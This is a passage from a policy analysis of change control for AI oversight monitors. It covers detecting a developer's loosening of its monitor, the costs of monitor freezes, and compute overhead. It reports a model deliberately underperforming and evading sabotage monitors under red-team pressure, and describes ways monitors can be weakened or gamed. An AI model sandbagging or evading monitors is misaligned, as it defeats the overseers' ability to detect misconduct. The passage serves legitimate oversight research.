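Searching the log for any striking cluster is even riskier. Green and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that some day will have eight or more is above 93%, although the chance for any particular day is below 1%. If an overseer looked at the invented log before choosing whether to test the periods before releases, audits, reporting deadlines or budget meetings, it would have about four chances to find a cluster. If each kind of period covered 10% of the year, the probability would rise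 from 0.008 to about 0.03.

The overseer should therefore fix the signs, comparison rates and pre-release periods before the year begins, and use a method designed for repeated testing. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) describe the usual form in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*. A running score rises as evidence accumulates, and an alarm goes off when the score crosses a limit chosen to control the risk of a false alarm over the whole period. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied such a method retrospectively to data that included the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 15 of them. Green and colleagues report that Spiegelhalter and others suggested statistical monitoring would have raised concerns about Shipman years earlier.

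One way to build the running score is to treat the test as a series of bets. The overseer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets before each change that it will be loosening. Using the rates of 90% and 70% again, a loosening multiplies the money by 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a tightening multiplies it by 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. If the developer is ordinary, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.7 × (0.9/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.1/0.3) = 1

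The overseer therefore cannot expect to profit from an ordinary developer. If 70% is the right rate for each new change, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the overseer checks. In the invented log, the dollar grows to $3.51 after the first five loosenings, falls to $1.17 after the July tightening and ends the year at $3.20. This protection against false alarms makes the test slow, because starting from $1, it would take 12 loosenings in a row to reach $20.

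A developer might also behave well for years before its behavior changes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, deal with this by adding a new dollar at every step. In the idealized version, where the normal pattern is known exactly, setting the alarm at $20 makes the average wait for a false alarm at least 20 observations, or two years at ten changes a year. A limit of $100 would extend that minimum to ten years but also delay real alarms.

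Their method also lets the bettor revise its bets as it learns, as long as it places each one before seeing the next result. An overseer could therefore switch its attention from sampling cuts to threshold changes halfway through the year without losing protection against false alarms. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on streams of text and images, not change logs. The method also assumes independent observations, but one budget decision can lead to several changes to a monitor, so the overseer would have to group these changes before betting.

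### When to open an inquiry

Opening an inquiry should require much less evidence than imposing a sanction. If finding a case of capture is worth at least five times the cost of an inquiry, the overseer should open one whenever the probability of capture exceeds one in five. The overseer should estimate that probability using cautious figures that allow for drift, busy periods and overlap between signs. For the invented log, the probability is 30% with the partial overlap described above, which is enough to open an inquiry, but it would be only 17%, which is too low, if all three signs had a single cause.

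At that trigger, most inquiries could end without a finding of capture. Medical rating systems have a similar problem with false alarms. A US system discussed in a 2012 paper by Spiegelhalter and colleagues labelled hospitals as unusually good or bad if they fell outside the middle 90% of results expected by chance. Chance alone would put 5% of hospitals at each end, and the system reported 10% to 15% at each end, so between a third and a half of its labels were probably wrong. England's healthcare regulator used its statistics to send inspectors to the hospitals that seemed most at risk, and also inspected others picked at random. An overseer that also examined some logs at random would make an inquiry less of an accusation, and would gradually learn how common capture is.

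During the inquiry, the developer should explain the pattern and hand over the records agreed in advance, which can be far more informative than the log. Suppose the overseer finds messages in which managers timed the cuts to keep alerts out of release reviews, and judges such messages 20 times as likely under capture. The probability of capture would rise from 30% to 89%. If the records instead showed a computing shortage that hit every team equally, and the overseer judged that 10 times as likely without capture, the probability would fall to 4%. An unusual number of deaths prompted the first police investigation of Shipman, which found too little evidence to bring charges. Investigators later found altered wills and medical records.

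The inquiry should also consider causes that are neither chance nor misconduct. Green and colleagues mention a neonatal ward in England where deaths rose and suspicion fell on individuals, until specialists matched the date of the increase to a change of milk formula supplier. A new accounting system or a faulty cost forecast could explain a series of cuts to a monitor.

A log that triggers no inquiry is not proof of good conduct. England publishes a statistic that compares deaths after admission to each hospital trust with the number expected. According to the *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2020), readers should treat a high figure as a "smoke alarm" that needs investigation, but should not immediately take a normal or low figure as a sign of good performance. The same caution applies to a monitor's log, particularly a short one, because a captured developer may have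 made too few changes for a pattern to stand out.

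## What change control costs in engineering flexibility

Change control makes it harder for a developer to weaken its monitor, but it also delays improvements. Emergency changes and changes authorized in advance can skip the wait. A new monitor model usually cannot, because it needs tests and an outside opinion first. Meanwhile, the old monitor has to watch models that did not exist when the baseline was registered.

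### How a frozen monitor ages

OpenAI released new models about once a month in the second half of 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, covers a family of three models. Updated versions followed on August 6, GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two smaller GPT-6 models later that month, and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 27. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two more in November. A monitor frozen in early July would have faced five further rounds of releases before the end of the year. Some of the new models were cheaper or only slightly altered, and an old monitor might handle them well, but the developer would have to test each one to find out.

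A single model release can make monitoring harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Giving the monitor more context does not fully solve the problem. According to the news site The Stack, Astra's system card reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol's at most output lengths.

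Transformer reports that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra can also solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour without writing out any of its reasoning, which is about ten times better than Sol. A monitor can still read the model's actions in such cases, but it has much less evidence of what the model intended.

OpenAI cautions that most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitor. The company has seen no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. That result is reassuring only if the flagging system recognizes misbehaviour equally well in both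 models, because an outdated monitor will also raise fewer flags.

OpenAI found in October that its Sol-based monitors outperformed those built on Terra or Luna, which suggests that a stronger monitor can recover some of the loss. But all three models belong to the same generation, so the comparison shows the value of a more capable monitor, not necessarily a newer one. Part of the gap also came from the monitoring prompt, which OpenAI had tuned for Sol.

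If a developer tests a new model with a prompt written for the old one, the new model is at a disadvantage. A fair comparison requires a suitable prompt for each model, and writing those prompts can take longer than running the test. A developer could also bias the comparison by tuning the prompt only for the model it prefers, perhaps because that model is cheaper. The change request should therefore state how much tuning each candidate received.

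An apparent decline in monitorability can also be a measurement error. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of deliberate underperformance in which a model seemed to become harder to monitor late in its training. By then the model had nearly stopped underperforming on purpose, so much of the score depended on ordinary wrong answers that looked deliberate by chance. The researchers now use some of their samples to decide which questions count and the rest to calculate the score. Under that rule, the late results were too unreliable to report. A developer that replaced its monitor because of the original figures would have spent weeks on a problem that may not have existed.

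### What six weeks of waiting costs

The cost of a delayed upgrade can be estimated with a short formula:

extra misses = serious events per month × reduction in the miss rate × months of waiting

In a hypothetical case, the monitored models cause four serious events a month. The current monitor misses 20% of them, an upgrade would miss 10%, and approval takes six weeks, or about 1.5 months:

4 × 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.6 extra misses

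This figure is an average over many such delays. In any one delay, the developer will probably miss either nothing extra or a single event. The figure is proportional to the number of serious events, which the developer can only guess. With one event every ten weeks instead of four a month, the average would be only 0.06 extra missed events.

Skipping the wait is also risky, because the upgrade may be faulty. If a fault stops the monitor from catching anything, the miss rate rises from 20% to 100%, and the damage depends on how long the fault lasts. We assume in the table that a six-week review would catch every such fault. The last column gives the fault probability at which releasing immediately and waiting would lead to the same expected number of misses.

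| Time before anyone notices the fault | Extra misses from a faulty upgrade | Break-even chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.1 | 84% |
| One week | 0.8 | 43% |
| One month | 3.2 | 16% |
| Three months | 9.6 | 6% |

If the developer would notice within a day that a monitor had stopped working, immediate release is better on average unless the upgrade is very likely to fail. Waiting for review is better even at a 6% risk of failure if the fault could last three months. A developer that gets better at noticing faults can therefore shorten its review. Ten planted cases a day would be enough to reveal a complete failure, because a working monitor that catches 80% of them would almost never miss all ten. They would not reveal that a monitor had stopped catching just one kind of case, so the developer should still run the replay set before release.

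Testing may take up less than half of a six-week delay. If the replay and the reading of changed cases take one week, they account for only 0.1 of the 0.6 extra misses, and the other five weeks are spent in a queue or in discussion. A deadline for the outside overseer would reduce the misses caused by waiting without removing any tests. The ten working days suggested earlier for an objection would account for 0.2 extra misses.

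The developer can also avoid the extra misses by restricting the monitored model until the new monitor is ready. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 with a model built for long-running tasks. OpenAI says the model showed failures that existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. The developer loses work during such a delay, which gives it a strong reason to finish the monitor quickly, but also to press the overseer for a hasty approval.

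### What surveys of software teams have found

The best-known evidence on whether formal approval makes software changes safer comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim analysed more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations, collected between 2014 and 2017. Respondents reported how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure and what share of changes caused failures. They also described how their teams approved changes.

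Teams that needed approval from an external body, such as a manager or a change board, released less often, delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover, and their changes did not fail less often. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes did not correlate with overall performance. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

DORA's 2019 report, based on about 1,000 new responses, found that organizations with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in its lowest-performing group. Teams in that group took one to six months to deliver a change, and 46% to 60% of their changes failed. The best teams took less than a day, and at most 15% of their changes failed. The groups are based on both speed and reliability, so the 2.6 figure doesn't establish that approval causes failures. The report also tested the link directly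 and found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

Slow approval may do harm by encouraging teams to save up their changes and release them together. If each change has a 5% chance of containing a fault, a batch of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. The same ten changes released separately would contain just as many faults on average, but engineers could trace each one more easily. With a monitor, batching would make it harder to tell which change lowered the detection rate.

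DORA's findings are correlations between survey answers from volunteers, who estimated their own teams' failure rates. Some companies may have introduced strict approval because they had suffered serious failures, which would make approval look worse than it is. Banks and other regulated businesses may both need formal approval and have older software that is harder to change.

DORA's findings also concern a different kind of approval, in which the external body usually works for the same company as the engineers and is there to catch mistakes. An outside overseer is there partly because its interests differ from the developer's, and the surveys do not show whether its approval prevents deliberate weakening of a monitor. They also count failures that somebody noticed, such as outages, whereas a weakened monitor may never produce a visible failure. DORA's results support letting routine changes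 skip outside approval, but they give little reason to drop outside review of major changes.

### Two fast changes that went wrong

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 and the Cloudflare failure of November 2025 both involved systems that detect threats. CrowdStrike, a security company, regularly sends its customers' computers new detection settings to help them recognize new kinds of attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent Windows computers settings that used 21 inputs, but its software on those computers supplied only 20. According to the company's root cause analysis, earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input. The software tried to read the missing input, and the computers crashed.

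CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty settings after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that they had affected 8.5 million devices by then, and staff had to repair many of these by hand. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's main software, but these settings went to everyone at once. The company had treated them as less risky than a software release, even though they could do just as much damage.

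Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage on November 18, 2025. The company traced it to a change in database access permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognize bots. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software failed across the network. Cloudflare needed about three hours to get most traffic flowing again.

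Nobody had edited the bot detector, so a rule that covered only its settings would not have required a review. An AI monitor is similarly exposed to changes in the databases and software that supply its sessions. The baseline cannot realistically list every system the monitor depends on, but the developer can test the whole path from session to alert after any of them changes.

Some Cloudflare customers were on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. For an AI monitor, this kind of failure is more dangerous than a crash. People notice a crash within minutes, but if a broken monitor scores every session as harmless, they can easily assume that nothing harmful happened.

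A committee might have missed both faults, since neither was obvious from a description of the change. A gradual release would probably have limited the damage. A developer could send 1% of sessions to the new monitor, compare its numbers of reviews and alerts with the old monitor's, and expand over several days if they look normal. This protects against sudden failures with much less delay than a six-week wait. It does little against a change that works as the developer intended and reduces detection, so major changes still need outside review.

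### How much computing power monitoring uses

A monitor's running costs give honest developers a constant reason to loosen it. The most widely quoted estimate comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), which says monitoring takes compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the amount varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. Inference is the computing a model does when it produces text or takes actions.

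Some press accounts are less precise. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a 20% burden on "aspects of training", which readers could easily mistake for a fifth of the whole training budget. If monitored inference accounts for 40% of a developer's computing, a 20% overhead on it is 8% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a company spokesperson described it as an overhead of internal research. When OpenAI extended monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra with tools, it mentioned a "significant compute cost" but gave no figure.

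Even 8% of a large computing budget is tempting to cut. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, according to thezvi. Computing power used for monitoring is unavailable for training or for customers. A team that proposed halving the sampling rate would have a real financial reason, because the change could free roughly a tenth of the computing power that the monitored work uses.

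Some kinds of monitoring can be done more cheaply. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its first constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In January 2026 it reported about 1% for a new version. *AI safety at the frontier* explains that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both adopted designs in which cheap probes examine everything and a language model reads only what the probes flag. Both systems look for misuse by people and don't address the possibility that a model might learn through training to evade the probes. In Google DeepMind's tests, known tricks also still evaded detection more than 1% of the time.

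The 1% and 20% figures therefore describe different jobs. OpenAI's August system also began with probes, and it still cost about 20% because later stages examined the agent's reasoning, actions and history. For a simple version with two stages:

total overhead = cost of the probes + share of traffic passed on × cost of a full review

Suppose the probes use 1% as much compute as the system they monitor, and reviewing all traffic would use 60%. The total overhead then depends mainly on how much traffic reaches the reviewer. If the probes flag 10% of traffic and the reviewer reads that plus a random 5% of the rest, it reads 14.5% of all traffic, and the total overhead is 9.7%.

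A new monitored model can change that figure even if the monitor stays the same. If the new model's ordinary work sets off the probes more often, on 25% of traffic, the reviewer reads about 29% and the overhead rises to 18%. This gives the developer a legitimate reason to make the probes less sensitive. Retraining the probes on the new model would be better, but if approval is slow, the developer could find it easier to cut the reviewer's sampling rate under a rule for temporary shortages. Approving a repair such as retraining should take no longer than approving a reduction in monitoring.

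A freeze can also keep a team paying for a more expensive model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra. A monitor that reads 30 billion tokens and writes 1 billion each month would cost about $70,000 a month on the old model and $35,000 on the new one, before any discounts. Delaying the switch by six weeks would therefore cost about $50,000.

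The new model is probably also better at many tasks. On OpenAI's internal set of error-inducing prompts, its error rate at low reasoning effort was 16.7%, down from 53.6%. But none of the published tests measured how well it monitors other models, so the developer would still need to run it on the replay set. The savings are a good reason to do that soon.

### Forced changes and staff time

A developer whose monitor uses another company's model may not be able to choose when to replace that model. Providers withdraw old models or update them under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 6, 2026) announces an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, which also replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. The July version remained in Codex and ChatGPT Work. API customers may have different terms, but they also depend on the provider's schedule.

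If a provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring the monitor's model and approval of a replacement takes 42, the developer has only 18 days to choose the new model, tune its prompt and test it. The overseer would then have to accept a poorly tested monitor or leave the agents unmonitored. Registering a backup model in advance, with its own prompt and replay results, would avoid that choice, but the developer would have to retest the backup regularly because it can also become outdated.

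A developer that runs its monitor on its own model can keep that model available for as long as it is willing to reserve the hardware. Retiring the model is therefore a business decision and should go through the same approval as any other major change. Otherwise, the developer could replace an inconveniently sensitive monitor without that approval by declaring that its model had reached end of life.

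Change control also takes a lot of staff time. A year with six major changes at 40 hours each and ten routine ones at five hours each would take 290 hours, about a sixth of one person's working year. These figures are guesses, and they leave out the overseer's time. They also understate the problem, because the few people who know how to test a monitor are usually the ones who could be improving it. False alarms take up these people's time too, and are the reason OpenAI already limits round-the-clock paging to its most sensitive training.

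Recording changes and the reasons for them is probably a small part of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a public change log with six dated entries from its first four weeks. In one, OpenAI explains that it corrected some health test results because of a misconfiguration. These were changes to a document, and no outsider had to approve them, but they show that a developer can publish dated reasons during a busy series of releases.

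### Running the old and new monitors in parallel

Developers can reduce the risk of an upgrade by running the old and new monitors on the same sessions for a trial period. If each monitor uses 20% as much compute as the sessions it monitors, running both on every session raises the total from 20% to 40%. Running the new one on a random tenth of sessions raises it to only 22%.

A parallel trial is good at revealing crashes, higher costs and extra false alarms, but much worse at measuring detection. With four serious events a month, a monitor that misses 20% and one that misses 10% would differ by an average of only 0.4 missed events a month, even if both read every session. If the trial sampled one-tenth of sessions, most months would contain no serious event. So the developer still needs planted and recorded cases to show that the new monitor catches more.

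Those tests can also make a new monitor look better than it is. If a team tries ten candidates that each have a true detection rate of 80%, and their errors are independent, the best score on 200 cases will average about 84%. The team could then report, in good faith, a four-point improvement that does not exist. It can avoid this by choosing the best candidate on one half of the cases and measuring it on the other half, much as Guan and colleagues separated the selection of questions from the scoring.

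The developer could also watch the results and end the trial in a week when the weaker monitor happens to look better. The developer and the overseer should fix the trial's length and measures beforehand. They should also agree that a person will read every serious alert from either monitor. If the new monitor's alerts go only to a test file, the developer could collect evidence of misconduct for weeks without acting on it or telling the overseer.

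Some developers might keep both monitors permanently. If the old one misses 20% of events, the new one misses 10%, and their errors are independent, only 2% of events escape both. If the old monitor catches nothing that the new one misses, 10% still escape. In the comments on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one reader recommended combining several models and assumed that older ones would be cheap to add. Someone doubted this in a reply, because newer models are often cheaper per token. The halved price of GPT-6.1 Terra supports that doubt, so the case for keeping an old monitor depends on whether it catches events that the new one misses.

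### Adding a new monitor before removing the old one

A stronger version of parallel running would let the developer put a new monitor into live use without approval, as long as the old one keeps running with its registered settings. Only removing the old monitor would need approval. The improvement would then take effect at once, and delays in approval would lead to extra computing use rather than missed events.

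If the monitored inference costs $10 million a month and each monitor adds 20%, running a second monitor for six weeks costs an extra $3 million. In the earlier example, that prevents 0.6 misses, or $5 million per miss prevented. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, so $5 million could be worth spending to catch an incident of that size. Most serious events would probably cost far less to investigate. The developer could limit the overlap to high-risk work. If that work is a fifth of sessions and contains 70% of the serious misconduct, the overlap costs $600,000 and prevents 0.42 misses, or about $1.4 million per miss prevented.

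Adding a monitor can overwhelm reviewers with alerts, so the limits on their workload still apply. The new monitor should at first have no power to stop an agent, because a faulty one could halt useful work across the company. It should also run separately enough that the old monitor keeps working if the new one crashes.

The rule gives the developer a way to weaken monitoring later. The developer could add an expensive second monitor, wait a few months and then cite the doubled cost as a reason to remove the better one. Or it could leave the old monitor officially in place but move its reviewers elsewhere. To prevent this, the overseer should compare the monitoring that would remain after any removal with both the original baseline and the best performance the two monitors achieved together. The overseer should also have a deadline for deciding, because it doesn't pay for running both monitors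 and might otherwise let the overlap continue indefinitely.

### Renewing the baseline on a schedule

A baseline with a fixed renewal date lets the developer make several improvements at once, so the two parties don't have to negotiate each one separately. How often to renew depends on how quickly the monitor's performance declines. The table assumes that an unchanged monitor misses an additional 2% of serious events with each month, that four serious events occur each month, and that a renewal takes 100 staff hours and fully restores performance.

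| Renewal | Staff hours per year | Extra misses per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1,200 | 0.5 |
| Every three months | 400 | 1.4 |
| Every six months | 200 | 2.9 |
| Every year | 100 | 5.8 |

Renewing quarterly instead of yearly prevents about 4.3 misses for 300 extra hours, or roughly 70 hours per miss prevented. Moving from quarterly to monthly renewal takes more than 800 hours per miss prevented. These figures make a quarterly schedule look sensible, but a model like Astra could make a monitor outdated suddenly instead of gradually. The developer would still have to retest the monitor after each new release for this reason, and should renew it early if it scores below the detection floor.

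A stable period between renewals also helps outside testers. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring from July 21 to August 11, 2026, according to Diario TI, but they assessed the version in use up to July 21. By the time their summary appeared on October 22, OpenAI had greatly expanded the system. The summary was useful because it exposed real weaknesses, but readers could not learn from it how well the current monitor worked. With a quarterly baseline, testers who worked quickly could publish while the version they examined was still running.

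At renewal, a developer could also hide a loosening change among improvements. For example, it could combine a better model that raises the detection rate by ten points with a cut in sampling that removes most of that gain, and the package would look like a modest improvement. The developer should therefore report the effect of each change separately as well as that of the whole package.

The parties also need a rule for what happens if they still disagree when the old baseline expires. If the new baseline takes effect automatically, the developer can get it by delaying the discussion. If the old one continues, the monitor becomes more outdated, and the overseer may accept a poor package to get an overdue improvement. Splitting the package avoids both problems. Changes that tighten the monitor would take effect on the renewal date, within the reviewers' limits, and changes that loosen it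 would wait until the dispute is settled.
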